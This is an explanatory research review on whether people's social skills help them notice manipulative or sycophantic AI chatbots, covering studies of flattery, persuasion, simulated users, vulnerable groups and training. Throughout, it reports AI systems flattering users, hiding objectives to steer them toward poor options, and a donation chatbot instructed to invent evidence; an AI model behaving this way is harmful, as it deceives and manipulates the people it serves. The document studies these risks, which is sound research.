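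Flattery also had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. Trusting the adviser to be fair may have made them more receptive to flattery. But people who already believed they were right might also call anyone who agreed with them objective.

Even if Adam is good at perspective-taking, he may not do it when he wants the chatbot to take his side. An experiment would therefore need to measure whether users consider the other person's perspective, as well as how well they can. It could borrow from *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), which pairs conflicts with replies that validate the user to different degrees and asks whether the assistant "over-validated my perspective". It would also need conflicts in which the user was right, to distinguish perceptive users from those who distrust all praise.

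### Does flattery weaken the skill needed to notice it?

Flattery might make people worse at perspective-taking, or less inclined to try it. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, the flattering AI raised the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its replies, much less often than the critical AI did. The researchers suggest that flattery may make users focus more on themselves, which would explain why they were less willing to make amends. If so, users would pay less attention to the person whose reaction could show them that the advice was bad.

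However, these figures describe what the AI wrote, not what users thought. When Ibrahim and colleagues tested the idea directly with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't reduce perspective-taking or make people blame the other person more. Their comparison was a neutral AI, whereas Cheng and colleagues used a condemning one. Both results would make sense if criticism prompts people to think about the other side and flattery doesn't change their thinking.

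One conversation may be too short to change a habit. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who regularly discussed personal matters with a sycophantic AI showed no loss of intellectual humility (roughly, the willingness to admit that one might be wrong) compared with those who used a neutral AI. They also didn't rate themselves more favourably against the average person, although Rathje and colleagues found this effect after short political conversations. So there is little sign so far that flattery damages the skill itself, but three weeks is short compared with years of use.

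Flattery may instead make people less likely to seek a second opinion. In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, 592 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral AI, then thought about raising it with a friend, relative or partner. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI felt more strongly that they had already discussed it enough, and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort. Both effects were small, and the researchers measured expectations, so people may still have had those conversations. But if Adam skips the talk with a friend who knows both him and Nina, he loses a chance to hear someone else's view of the rota.

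## Do better social skills predict better detection of AI manipulation?

No study seems to have tested people's social skills and then measured how well they tell manipulative chatbots from honest ones. The closest attempt is a student thesis about AI-generated portraits. A larger study of 667 people found that users who take an AI's perspective get more out of it, but the AI had no hidden objective. The question remains open, with reasonable arguments for three different answers.

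### Three hypotheses

Social skill may protect users from manipulation. Someone good at working out motives might ask why a shop's headphone chatbot keeps changing the subject from the battery, and conclude that the shop is trying to sell a particular pair.

Social skills may also make no difference to detection. If a chatbot's manner carries no information about its objective, skill at reading that manner can't help. Or socially skilled users may never think to apply their skills to a machine.

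Or skill may expose users, by drawing them into treating the AI as a person. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) lists three reasons why people attribute minds to others: to understand what it is like to be them, to predict what they will do, and to connect with them. A chatbot that talks fluently about a user's day gives that user all three reasons. People who see a mind in an AI also tend to trust it more, according to earlier research cited by Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*

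The argument that better social skills make users more vulnerable to AI manipulation is incomplete, because users don't need those skills to see a mind in a chatbot. A user could believe that a chatbot has feelings and still be bad at judging what anyone feels. Users who treat a chatbot as a person also won't necessarily trust it, since they could regard it as a pushy salesman.

The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for socially skilled users compared with less skilled ones.

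| Hypothesis | Manipulative chats flagged | Honest chats flagged | Sensitivity (d′) | Belief shift toward the hidden target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill protects | More | No more | Higher | Smaller |
| Skill makes no difference | As many | As many | The same | The same |
| Skill exposes | Fewer | No fewer | Lower | Larger |

It's also possible that skill changes only how suspicious users are. If skilled users flagged fewer chats, both manipulative and honest, they could tell the two apart as well as other people and still be harmed more, because they would act on more bad advice.

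Different skills could also have opposite effects. Reasoning about motives might protect users while sensitivity to emotion makes them more vulnerable, so a study that combined the two into one score could show no effect.

### The closest studies

Most of the relevant experiments lacked either a measure of social skill or a non-manipulative comparison. Hart and colleagues measured social awareness, but all their emails were scams. Sabour and colleagues used both manipulative and neutral chatbots but did not test participants' social skills.

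*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) measured both people's empathy and their response to a persuasive chatbot. In the study, 360 people in Britain and the European Union spent three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a wildlife charity. The chatbot had eight versions, each of which sounded optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The charity was fictional, and the researchers had instructed every version to make up realistic data and stories. After the chat, participants decided how much of an imaginary €10 to give.

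Before the chat, participants filled in a questionnaire about their general tendency to feel empathy and take other people's perspectives. Genç and colleagues listed this kind of empathy as a control variable, and they reported no test of whether more empathetic people responded differently to the eight versions (a moderation effect).

The researchers do report a link between donations and a different kind of empathy. After deciding how much to give, participants rated their empathy for the charity and its cause, and each additional point was associated with €1.89 more in donations. This doesn't show that empathetic people are easier to manipulate, because participants who had just given generously may have reported more sympathy to match, and caring about displaced animals isn't a skill at understanding others. The experiment also can't measure detection, because participants weren't asked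 whether they had noticed the invented evidence and there was no honest version for comparison.

The Groningen student thesis, *Learning to Detect AI-Generated Images* (Bevers, 2026), measured a kind of detection. The 267 people analysed, mainly psychology students, sorted 48 portraits into real photographs and AI-generated images and took an eight-question version of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test. People who scored higher on the eyes test were slightly more accurate on the portraits, but the correlation of 0.12 just missed statistical significance (P = 0.051). Some participants had first practised on labelled examples, which made them much more accurate. After Bevers adjusted for this practice, the link became significant (P = 0.003). Each extra correct answer on the eyes test was associated with 1.7 percentage points more accuracy on the portraits.

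This result deserves little weight. The thesis includes a warning that the university's approval doesn't guarantee the quality of the research and that the thesis may not be suitable as an academic source. Older participants were considerably less accurate (age and accuracy correlated at −0.40), and the main analysis didn't adjust for age. Both tasks also involve looking closely at faces, so people who are attentive to faces could do well on both without being better at understanding minds. Bevers found that skill at finding simple shapes inside complex ones was unrelated to accuracy, which rules out one visual explanation, but that test involves no faces and so can't rule out attentiveness to them.

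Even a solid result would concern telling AI images from photographs, which doesn't involve detecting a motive. Evidence about AI-written text doesn't show the same pattern. Bevers cites a study by Chein and colleagues in which people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were better at telling AI-written text from human writing. Empathy was not significantly related to success.

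### Confidence in spotting deepfakes

Abraham and colleagues (2023) surveyed 200 Indonesians aged 18 to 25 about their confidence in recognising AI deception, as described in *New research links personality traits to confidence in recognizing artificial intelligence deception* (Dolan, 2026). Participants completed a personality questionnaire and rated how capable they felt of noticing signs of a deepfake, such as odd eye movements or a facial expression that doesn't fit the words. They didn't judge any real or fake videos, so the survey didn't measure their ability to detect deepfakes.

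More agreeable people were more confident, while people who scored higher on honesty-humility were less confident. The other four traits, including extraversion, were not significantly related to confidence. None of the six traits measures social skill. Abraham told Dolan that confidence is "an unreliable shield" against deception. This may well be true, as it seems to be with human lies, but the survey can't show it because it didn't test accuracy.

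The link with agreeableness is still interesting because Sarno, Harris and Black found that agreeable people were more vulnerable to phishing. If both results hold for the same people, some of those who feel safest may be among the easiest to fool, but the two studies looked at different populations and kinds of deception.

### Getting good answers out of an AI

The best evidence that social skill matters at all when people use AI concerns cooperation. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) analysed data from 667 people who answered questions on subjects such as mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants answered some questions alone and others with help from either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model. According to Northeastern University's *Want to get better at using AI?*, people working alone answered about 56% of questions correctly, compared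 with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's performance by 29 percentage points and Llama by 23.

Raw scores can't show who is good at working with an AI, because a person may get easier questions in one half of the experiment or may simply be good at physics. Riedl and Weidmann therefore used item response theory, a method that test designers use to separate a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They gave each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ). In the simplest model of this kind, the chance of a correct answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty:

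chance when working alone = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − difficulty))

When a person answers a question with AI, κ replaces θ. As an example with invented numbers, suppose two people face a question with a difficulty of 1.

| Person | Ability alone (θ) | Chance alone | Ability with AI (κ) | Chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 50% | 1.5 | 62% |
| Ben | 0 | 27% | 2 | 73% |

Riedl and Weidmann found that they needed separate measures for how well people solve problems alone and how well they solve them with an AI, so someone who is worse alone can still do better with the AI. People with better theory of mind did better with the AI but no better alone. Each person's perspective-taking also varied from moment to moment, and this affected the quality of the AI's replies.

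That last result suggests that Riedl and Weidmann measured theory of mind from the conversations, since a test taken once, such as the Strange Stories, gives each person a single score. Riedl's examples also concern how people write to the AI. Northeastern University reports that some participants wrote "Help me answer this question" without including the question, while others explained that they were bad at maths and wanted an explanation fit for a 12-year-old.

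If the theory-of-mind score comes from people's messages, part of the finding is unsurprising. A message that contains the question will get a better answer than one that doesn't, whether the writer considered what the AI knew or was just thorough. There would also be little reason to expect the score to predict solo performance, because people working alone don't write messages. A separate test of theory of mind would show whether people who understand others well write better prompts.

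### Why good collaboration isn't good detection

Riedl and Weidmann's participants had to consider what information the AI had. Someone could be good at that and still never think about what the AI's operator wants, which a user has to consider to detect manipulation.

Trust also helps when the adviser is honest. GPT-4o was right 71% of the time, so an average participant who copied all its answers would have gained about 15 points over working alone. The same habit would make that person easy for a chatbot to manipulate. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) points out that simply comparing results with and without AI doesn't show whether the AI added to the person's work or replaced it. Copying can't explain the whole benefit, because people also improved with Llama, which was less accurate than they were.

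The messages that help an honest AI can also help a manipulative one. A user who tells an AI tutor that they are bad at maths gets a clearer explanation. If they tell a lender's chatbot the same thing while asking about a loan, they reveal that they may not check the interest. A considerate user who volunteers a lot of background could be giving a manipulative AI the information it needs.

But a user who keeps track of what they have told the AI may also notice when it ignores something. The headphone customer who remembers asking for a long battery life can more easily notice that the chatbot has avoided the subject. So Riedl and Weidmann's result is compatible with skill protecting users from manipulation, exposing them to it or making no difference.

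### Why simulated users can't settle it

Researchers could save time and money by having language models play the users. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues did this in 23,400 conversations to study which users treat an AI as having a mind. They gave each simulated user one of 13 characteristics, such as "You are outgoing and talkative", and measured how often the user's messages treated the assistant as something that thinks, knows or feels. Asking the assistant "What do you think?" or confiding in it counted.

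On average, nine of the 13 user characteristics made messages that treated the assistant as having a mind more common. Attachment anxiety, a worry about losing closeness to others, added the most, at 13.4 percentage points, and extraversion added 12.1. Instructing the assistant to be sycophantic had almost no effect on how often users treated it this way.

The results depended heavily on which model played the user. Attachment anxiety added 24.0 points when Claude Haiku 5.5 played the user but only 1.6 when GPT-6.1 Sol did, so using only one model could have led to a very different conclusion about anxious users. Overall, the share of users' messages that treated the assistant as having a mind ranged from 18% to 53% across models.

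Using more models wouldn't solve the basic problem, which is that a model told to be anxious imitates its picture of an anxious person, and that picture may be wrong. Simulating social skill would be harder still, because a model told to be bad at reading people still has its own ability to read them. If it failed to notice manipulation, that might only be role-play. The experiment would show what the model has learned about socially unskilled people, including any stereotypes.

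Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues say that simulated users are not people and present their results as hypotheses to test in human studies. They cite another project that ran the same kind of experiment with both people and simulated users and found that the AI's characteristics mattered much more to people. They also warn against treating the weak response to sycophancy as evidence that sycophantic assistants are safe.

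The characteristics that consistently made simulated users treat the assistant as having a mind were mostly needs, such as wanting closeness or someone to listen. If the same is true of people, a lonely user may be more likely than a perceptive one to treat a chatbot as a friend. These results suggest measuring such needs in people, because a study that measured only social skill could confuse its effects with those of loneliness.

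### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would need a performance test of social skill, a mix of honest and manipulative agents, and measures of both detection and belief shift. None of these is new, but nobody seems to have combined them in one study.

Participants would take the skill tests a few days before the chats, so that the tests' stories about lies and bluffs don't put them on their guard. The tests should score reasoning about motives and understanding of emotions separately, and be hard enough that healthy adults' scores differ. Participants should also take a general reasoning test, since people who reason well may do well on every task. They should also answer questions about loneliness and whether they see AIs as having minds.

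The agents would all use the same model and tone, but only some would have a hidden objective. In each conversation with a manipulative agent, the agent would promote a poor option that an honest agent would have no reason to favour. Honest agents should sometimes make ordinary mistakes so that participants can't succeed by flagging all bad advice.

The researchers would give participants no warning before the first conversation, then ask an open question about the agent to see who becomes suspicious unprompted. They would then reveal that some agents have hidden objectives and ask participants to judge the remaining agents.

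To measure belief shift, the researchers would take how far each participant moves toward the poor option with manipulative agents and subtract how far they move toward it with honest ones. Otherwise, someone who changes their mind easily in any conversation would look easy to manipulate.

A dozen conversations may be too few to measure an individual's d′ reliably. If judgements of chatbots are as inconsistent as Law and colleagues' lie-detection scores (a reliability of 0.15), and the skill test has a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.30 would be measured as only about 0.10.

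Participants could also judge transcripts of other people's conversations, which takes much less time than chatting. With 40 transcripts, the reliability of the detection score would rise to about 0.37 and the expected correlation to about 0.16. The study would still need live conversations to measure belief shift, because people reading a transcript aren't the target of the manipulation.

The formula also gives an infinite d′ for a perfect score, where a participant flags all 20 manipulative transcripts and none of the 20 honest ones. Researchers commonly avoid this by adding 0.5 to the number of flags and 1 to the number of transcripts in each category, which gives this participant a d′ of about 4.

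### How many people the study would need

The number of participants depends on the size of the correlation the researchers want to be able to detect. They usually aim for 80% power, which means that if the correlation really is that size, they have an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result. For the usual 5% threshold, the number needed is approximately:

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

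Here r is the observed correlation between the scores, which unreliable tests have already reduced. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% threshold, and 0.84, for 80% power. If r is 0.20, z is 0.203 and n is about 194.

| Correlation | People needed | Chance that someone with above-average social skill is also above average at detection | Margin of error with that many people |
|---|---|---|---|
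| 0.20 | 194 | 56% | ±0.14 |
| 0.10 | 783 | 53% | ±0.07 |
| 0.05 | 3,140 | 52% | ±0.035 |

Halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number of people needed to find it. The percentages assume both scores follow a bell curve, and they would be 50% if skill and detection were unrelated. A correlation of 0.05 would therefore be almost useless for predicting which users will notice manipulation, and it may not be worth recruiting 3,140 people to find one that small.

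Past experiments would have been too small to detect a weak link between social skills and detection even if they had included the right tests. Sabour and colleagues had 154 people talk to manipulative agents. A study of that size has only about a 23% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10.

A result that isn't significant doesn't prove that there is no link, so the last column of the table matters most if skill makes no difference. If 194 people produced a correlation of exactly zero, the true value could still plausibly be anywhere from −0.14 to 0.14. With 783 people, that range would narrow to −0.07 to 0.07. The researchers should decide before the study how small a correlation would be too small to matter, then recruit enough people to rule out anything larger.

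## Which users are at greater risk, and is social cognition the reason?

No study seems to have tested whether autistic adults, children, older people or lonely people are worse than others at noticing a manipulative AI. Researchers have studied related skills in these groups, such as catching human liars, telling AI-made content from human work, or resisting seeing a chatbot as a person. Some of the groups did worse than their comparison groups, but there is little evidence that weaker social cognition was the reason.

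### Autistic adults

Many autistic people have difficulty working out what others are thinking, an ability called theory of mind. If theory of mind helps people catch liars, autistic adults should catch fewer of them. Williams, Nicholson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Can you spot a liar?* with 27 autistic and 27 non-autistic adults of similar age and IQ.

Participants watched 20 clips of students answering questions about an earlier experiment, in which the students could have cheated by looking at an answer sheet while the experimenter was out of the room. Every student denied cheating, and half of them were lying. Ten clips showed "transparent" students, whose honesty or dishonesty earlier viewers had found easy to judge. The other ten showed students who were hard to read or gave the wrong impression.

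| | Autistic adults | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Right about transparent students | 73% | 86% |
| Right about the other students | 48% | 46% |
| Students judged honest | 55% | 57% |

The autistic participants misjudged the transparent students, who gave clear signs of whether they were lying, roughly twice as often as the comparison group did, a large difference by the usual standards (0.86 standard deviations). Neither group did better than guessing with the other students. Both groups called slightly more than half of the students honest, so the autistic participants were not simply more trusting. They were worse at telling liars from honest students, but only when the students were transparent.

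The percentages in the table are converted from Williams and colleagues' scores, which are the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. The autistic group scored 0.46 on the transparent students, which means that 73% of its verdicts were right. *The Brunswik Lens Model* (Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues, 2024), a review of research on autism and deception, misreports this score as 46% accuracy, which would mean autistic adults did worse than chance at judging the easiest speakers.

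The two groups also overlapped considerably. If the scores followed bell curves, a randomly chosen autistic participant would have outscored a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 27% of the time. This fits Blackhurst and colleagues' point that some autistic adults may detect lies as well as anyone else or better. They suggest that people who pay little attention to averted eyes and fidgeting, which are poor signs of lying, may have more attention left for a speaker's words and voice. Nobody had tested that suggestion when they wrote.

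Williams and colleagues expected theory of mind to explain the difficulty, but they measured it only in a separate experiment, not in the autistic group. The 216 students in that experiment, who reported no history of autism, judged the same clips, took the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, and described silent animations in which two triangles seem to trick or coax each other. They also filled in a questionnaire about autistic traits, with statements such as "I find social situations easy".

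Students with more autistic traits were worse at judging the transparent speakers (a correlation of −0.26). Theory-of-mind scores were almost unrelated to accuracy (0.09), and adjusting for them barely changed the link with autistic traits (−0.25). When the researchers split the sample at random, the link appeared in both halves, which is encouraging, but a new sample with new clips would be a stronger check.

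Williams and colleagues conclude that lie detection isn't directly related to theory of mind. However, the eyes test is a doubtful measure, and Blackhurst and colleagues add that the students had no diagnosis and scored in the normal range on both tests, so theory of mind might still matter among autistic adults. Williams and colleagues suggest instead that people who socialise less get less practice at learning how liars behave, and that weighing several cues at once may overload people who find it hard to keep track of a lot of information. In either case, an autistic adult could understand that people lie for gain and still miss the signs.

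Experiments like these may also miss part of the problem, because they prompt participants to consider that the speaker may be lying. Blackhurst and colleagues point out that in daily life a person must first suspect that the speaker might be planting a false belief, which itself takes theory of mind. An autistic adult might notice that a salesman's behaviour has changed without suspecting that he is lying. This is a prediction, and the review also suggests that some autistic adults could instead be quicker to suspect a threat, because more than 40% have an anxiety disorder. *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, a later study of how autistic adults judge spoken accounts, still reports that relatively little is known about the subject.

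### From transparent liars to chatbots

The finding about transparent speakers may not apply to AI, because the autistic participants missed verbal slips, and a chatbot can pursue a hidden objective without making such slips. One liar answered "no" when the interviewer asked if he was telling the truth, then hurriedly corrected himself. Another said "I guess no" when asked about cheating. If a chatbot is like the hard-to-read students, autistic users may be at no disadvantage, because everyone will do badly at detecting its deception.

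Autistic adults might even do comparatively well when the evidence is in the advice rather than the adviser's manner. Tilkeridou and colleagues describe earlier research in which autistic children had no difficulty identifying deception from physical cues but couldn't interpret it through social interaction. If a chatbot keeps leaving out the battery life of one pair of headphones, users can notice the omission without reading faces or tone. We don't yet know whether autistic adults use such clues more than other people do.

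Research on autistic people's use of chatbots has so far examined their reasons for using them and their concerns. According to *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), earlier studies found that many autistic users value a chatbot's advice because they see it as objective, supportive and free of judgement. They often ask about relationships. In one of those studies, participants preferred a chatbot to a human adviser for questions about communicating at work, partly because of its structured answers and "earnest" tone. Professionals who looked at the advice warned that it could mislead or harm users and often assumed a non-autistic point of view.

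This creates a risk that has little to do with skill at detection. The self-identified autistic people in *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (2026) used ChatGPT to translate between autistic and non-autistic ways of communicating, among other things. Someone in Adam's position, who asks a chatbot what his flatmate's angry text meant, is relying on it for the information he would need to check its advice. If it flatters him, its account of Nina will probably favour him too. Believing that the chatbot is objective could make this worse, since Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective.

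Autistic users can be critical of chatbots, though. Some participants in the earlier studies complained that the chatbot jumped to wrong conclusions about them, and others worried about their privacy or feared that it would stigmatize them if they disclosed their autism. Users with such doubts may be more inclined to check an AI's advice.

### Children

Children meet AI in games, smart speakers and homework, and it is often unlabelled. *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence* (Langer, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 37 American children aged 6 to 10 could tell AI-made content from human work. The children first heard about a teacher called Ms. Shelby and a "SmartBot", and watched the SmartBot write a story about space and make a picture of a dog. They then saw 128 short texts, artworks, faces and pictures of objects, and decided whether Ms.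 Shelby or the SmartBot had made each one. The researchers told them that exactly half came from the SmartBot.

The children were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for 49 adults who did the same task. They did best with objects (54%) and worst with faces (43%), and they tended to attribute too many items to the human. Faces were hard partly because AI-generated faces can look at least as real as photographs, and earlier studies found that adults make the same mistake.

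Older children did no better than younger ones, and neither did those with higher scores for abstract reasoning or vocabulary. With only 37 children, the study could easily have missed a true correlation of 0.3 in either direction. It did not test theory of mind, so it can't show whether children who understand other people better are harder to fool.

Children who used more technology at home were less accurate, with a correlation of −0.52. Langer and colleagues suggest that these children may be so used to AI-made content that they no longer find it odd. Alternatively, they may know newer, more polished systems and therefore mistake the experiment's flawed pictures, which came from older models, for human work. In that case, they would have been misled by accurate knowledge of newer AI.

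The link may not be so strong. The children's sensitivity scores (d′) had a standard deviation of 0.22, about what they would have had if each child had tossed a coin 128 times. Since chance alone would produce about this much variation, there was little real difference between the children for technology use, or anything else, to explain. The measure of technology use was also crude. Parents reported how often their child had used each kind of device in the past week, from televisions to robot toys, and the researchers added up the answers. Every parent said their child had not used generative AI, yet many of the children mentioned AI when they explained their choices.

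The children's beliefs about the SmartBot may matter more for manipulation than their scores do.

| Belief about the SmartBot | Children who agreed |
|---|---|
| It is alive | 5% |
| It has feelings | 22% |
| It always gives correct information | 22% |
| It can think for itself | 49% |
| It can make decisions | 49% |
| It chooses to do things | 51% |

Most of the children knew that the SmartBot could be wrong, but on average they attributed about as much agency to it as to Ms. Shelby. A child who thinks an AI makes its own choices might be more likely to question its motives, but might also overlook the motives of the company behind it. Children who saw the SmartBot as more human-like were somewhat less accurate at judging who made a picture, though the correlation (−0.28) could be due to chance. Nobody in the experiment was trying to deceive or persuade the children.

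### Older adults

Memory, hearing, experience and social life all change with age, so a difference between older and younger users could have many causes. It also isn't clear that older people are easier to fool. In the scam study of adults aged 18 to 82, the younger half was more susceptible.

*Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,485 Americans from four generations. Participants clicked on 20 ready-made questions about cooking, travel, careers, illnesses and medicines, and read answers they believed came from an AI system. Some also heard a voice read the answers aloud. Participants rated how accurate and how risky each answer was and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated how human-like and trustworthy the system seemed.

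The youngest group, aged 18 to 26, saw the system as the least human-like and trusted it least. Baby Boomers, aged 58 to 77, saw it as more human-like than average, but the gap between the two groups was only about 1.6 points on a scale that runs to 25. Hearing the voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate at every age.

Although the Baby Boomers saw the AI as human-like, they rated its answers as less accurate than average, as did the youngest group. This weakens the argument that anthropomorphism makes people credulous, at least for simple questions and answers without any emotional bond.

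The lower ratings don't show that either group is good at detecting bad advice. All the answers were accurate as far as the researchers knew, so doubting them was a mistake. This experiment can't separate discernment from general suspicion because it had no bad answers for comparison. The earlier experiments couldn't either, because they showed people only scams.

Older participants were more likely than younger ones to say they would check answers about illnesses and medicines, but less likely to say they would check answers about cooking, travel and careers. Cohn and colleagues point out that people over 60 often have a health condition and take several medicines, so a wrong answer could do them more harm. This explanation is about stakes and experience rather than social cognition. It also suggests that an older user might catch a misleading claim about a pill but miss one about a holiday.

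The study compared people of different ages at one point in time, so it can't show whether people become more inclined to see AI as human-like as they age or whether those born before the internet have always been so. It also didn't measure how much experience each person had with AI. Age differences can also depend on the medium. In earlier work cited by Cohn and colleagues, which tested German speakers aged 18 to 64, older participants were less likely to recognise AI-generated audio but were no worse with images or text.

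The most direct evidence that social cognition explains an age difference comes from research on human lies. Tilkeridou and colleagues cite a study in which people over 60 were worse than younger adults at detecting lies, and their weaker recognition of emotions accounted for at least part of the difference. This weakness wouldn't put older users at a disadvantage with a text chatbot, which shows no face. It might when an AI speaks or appears on video, but only if the AI's voice or expression revealed its objective.

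### Mild cognitive impairment

Tilkeridou and colleagues studied a narrower group, 76 Greek patients aged 60 to 87 with amnestic mild cognitive impairment. People with this condition have noticeable memory problems but manage daily life normally, and some later develop Alzheimer's disease. For comparison, the researchers gave the same task to 55 highly educated adults in their late teens or twenties.

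Participants imagined that a partner, either a friend or a stranger, rolled a die in private and reported the result. The partner would receive the reported number in euros and the participant would receive the rest of €6, so a report of six would leave the participant with nothing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely each report was to be a lie and how much they would like to see the die.

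The only clue in this task is who gains, so it resembles the headphone customer's problem more closely than the lie-detection clips do. The young adults used this clue, as they were 3.9 points more suspicious of a six than of a one and keener to check the six. The patients were about half a point more suspicious of a six than of a three, but they didn't clearly distinguish a six from a one, and they weren't keener to check the six than the other numbers.

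Tilkeridou and colleagues think weaker theory of mind may be responsible, since other studies have found it in people with this condition. They didn't test this, and several other explanations are possible. The patients had to remember an unfamiliar payment rule, and anyone who mixed up the two shares would suspect the wrong number. They were also about 47 years older than the comparison group on average, and only 36% of them had more than 12 years of education. Tilkeridou and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of impairment from those of ageing or schooling without healthy people of the same age and education.

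Another possible explanation is motivational. As people get older, they tend to pay more attention to pleasant things and less to unpleasant ones, so the patients may have preferred to think well of their partner. Someone who assumes the partner is kind might even suspect a report of one, because a generous partner could have lied to give the participant more. Among the patients, neither age nor scores on a general cognitive test predicted suspicion.

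Memory problems could make a chatbot's manipulation harder to detect, even for people whose theory of mind is intact. A customer who forgets having asked for a long battery life can't notice that the chatbot has avoided the subject for ten turns. Researchers could test whether memory or social reasoning is the obstacle by keeping the whole conversation on screen and reminding participants of their original request. If the patients then caught as many manipulative chatbots as healthy people of their age, memory would be the more likely cause. If they still caught fewer, difficulty in reasoning about motives would become a more likely explanation.

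### Lonely people and people who want company

In the simulations by Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues, imaginary users who craved closeness were among the most likely to treat an assistant as having a mind. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* reports an experiment with real people. The researchers randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished, including 78 in the chatbot group.

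Loneliness at the start had no detectable relation to how human-like people later found the chatbot (a correlation of 0.03). Wanting contact at that moment, measured with statements such as "I want or need company right now", did predict it, with a correlation of 0.40. Lonely people do not always want company, because those who have been lonely for a long time may come to distrust others and stop seeking them out. A label such as "lonely user" may therefore identify the wrong people. However, the study had only 78 participants, so the true correlation for loneliness could plausibly be as high as 0.25.

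Using the chatbot may also have strengthened the wish for contact. The two groups were alike on the first day, but after one and two weeks the chatbot group wanted company more than the word-game group did. The difference had disappeared by the end of the third week. Because the researchers assigned the activities randomly, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the correlations.

In the trial's exploratory analysis of 29 characteristics, people who rated themselves as less socially competent tended to see the chatbot as more human-like. This is weak evidence against the idea that socially skilled users are most likely to treat an AI as a person, because self-rated competence is a poor measure of skill and 29 characteristics are too many for a sample of 78. When the researchers used a more conservative method, the wish for contact was still associated with seeing the chatbot as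 human-like, but social competence was not.

The trial did not test detection. Nobody gave Replika a hidden objective for the experiment or asked participants whether it was trying to influence them. Concluding that people who want company are easier to manipulate requires assuming that seeing a chatbot as human-like makes its motives harder to see. *Technological folie à deux*, a paper on chatbots and mental health, similarly argues that an emotional relationship with a chatbot is perhaps the strongest obstacle to judging its replies dispassionately, and adds that users typically underestimate how much chatbots flatter them.

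That argument is plausible, and the Baby Boomers' doubts about accurate answers don't refute it, because rating 20 answers from an unfamiliar system doesn't create attachment. If the argument is right, motivation explains the greater risk. A user who depends on a chatbot for company has something to lose by concluding that it is manipulative, so they may avoid that conclusion even if they read other people well.

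## Can training help people detect AI manipulation?

Short lessons and warnings can make people harder for a chatbot to persuade, at least for a few minutes. It is unclear whether they also make people better at telling a manipulative chatbot from an honest one, because trials with chatbots have so far mostly measured resistance to persuasion.

In *How emotional intelligence is the best defence against GenAI threats*, a 2024 World Economic Forum article, Işık and Goswami advise businesses to offer workshops on emotional triggers, run simulated scams and give staff time to reflect before acting. Their support is anecdotal, and emotional intelligence wasn't obviously what helped in the two cases where someone detected the scam. A manager at a cybersecurity company became suspicious of a voice message from someone posing as his chief executive because he knew that staff shouldn't discuss sensitive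 business over informal channels. A Ferrari executive exposed a fake call by asking a question that only the real chief executive could answer. People with little insight into emotions could learn to follow company communication rules or check a caller's identity.

In one study described earlier, adults with higher emotional intelligence were less susceptible to scams, but this doesn't show that raising someone's emotional intelligence would protect them. A course could try to raise emotional intelligence, or it could teach people to ask what a speaker wants or to recognise particular tactics.

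### Practice at reading people

Most of the evidence on training comes from studies of human lies. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) pooled 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training improved accuracy by about a third of a standard deviation. In the 11 studies that scored lies and truths separately, training improved detection of lies by 0.42 standard deviations but made little difference to recognition of truths (0.06).

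The training seems to have improved people's judgement, because if it had only made them more suspicious, they would have recognised fewer truths. But the gain is modest. In Bond and DePaulo's pooled experiments, judges flagged 47% of lies and 39% of truths as lies, a d′ of about 0.2. Suppose the shares of lies and truths that each person flags both have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, as they would by chance with about six clips of each kind. Training would then raise the share of lies flagged to about 55% and leave the share of truths flagged at about 38%. The resulting d′ would be a little over 0.4, about double the original figure but still low.

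Training on what liars say had larger effects than training on faces, gestures or tone of voice. This fits the argument that users should judge a chatbot by its advice rather than its manner.

In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues tested a course in recognising micro-expressions, very brief facial expressions that some psychologists believe reveal hidden feelings. They randomly assigned 90 people to this course, a bogus course or no training, then showed everyone five videos of people lying or telling the truth. The trained group did no better at detecting lies. However, with about 30 people per group judging five videos each, two group averages would typically differ by about six percentage points through chance alone. A benefit of the average size that Hauch and colleagues found would be only about seven points, so the experiment could easily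 have missed it.

Practice with labelled examples might help some autistic adults get better at catching human liars, if Williams and colleagues are right that they miss obvious ones partly because they lack experience. But training people to listen for slips such as "I guess no" would do little against a chatbot that doesn't make them. Examples of one-sided advice and suspicious omissions would be more relevant.

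### Asking what the speaker wants

Hart advised people to think about a sender's intentions before answering an email. In *How to Outsmart an AI*, Zeller (2026) suggests more generally that the familiar tools of sceptical thinking may help people resist manipulative AI. Such advice is easy to give, so it would be valuable even if it worked only moderately well.

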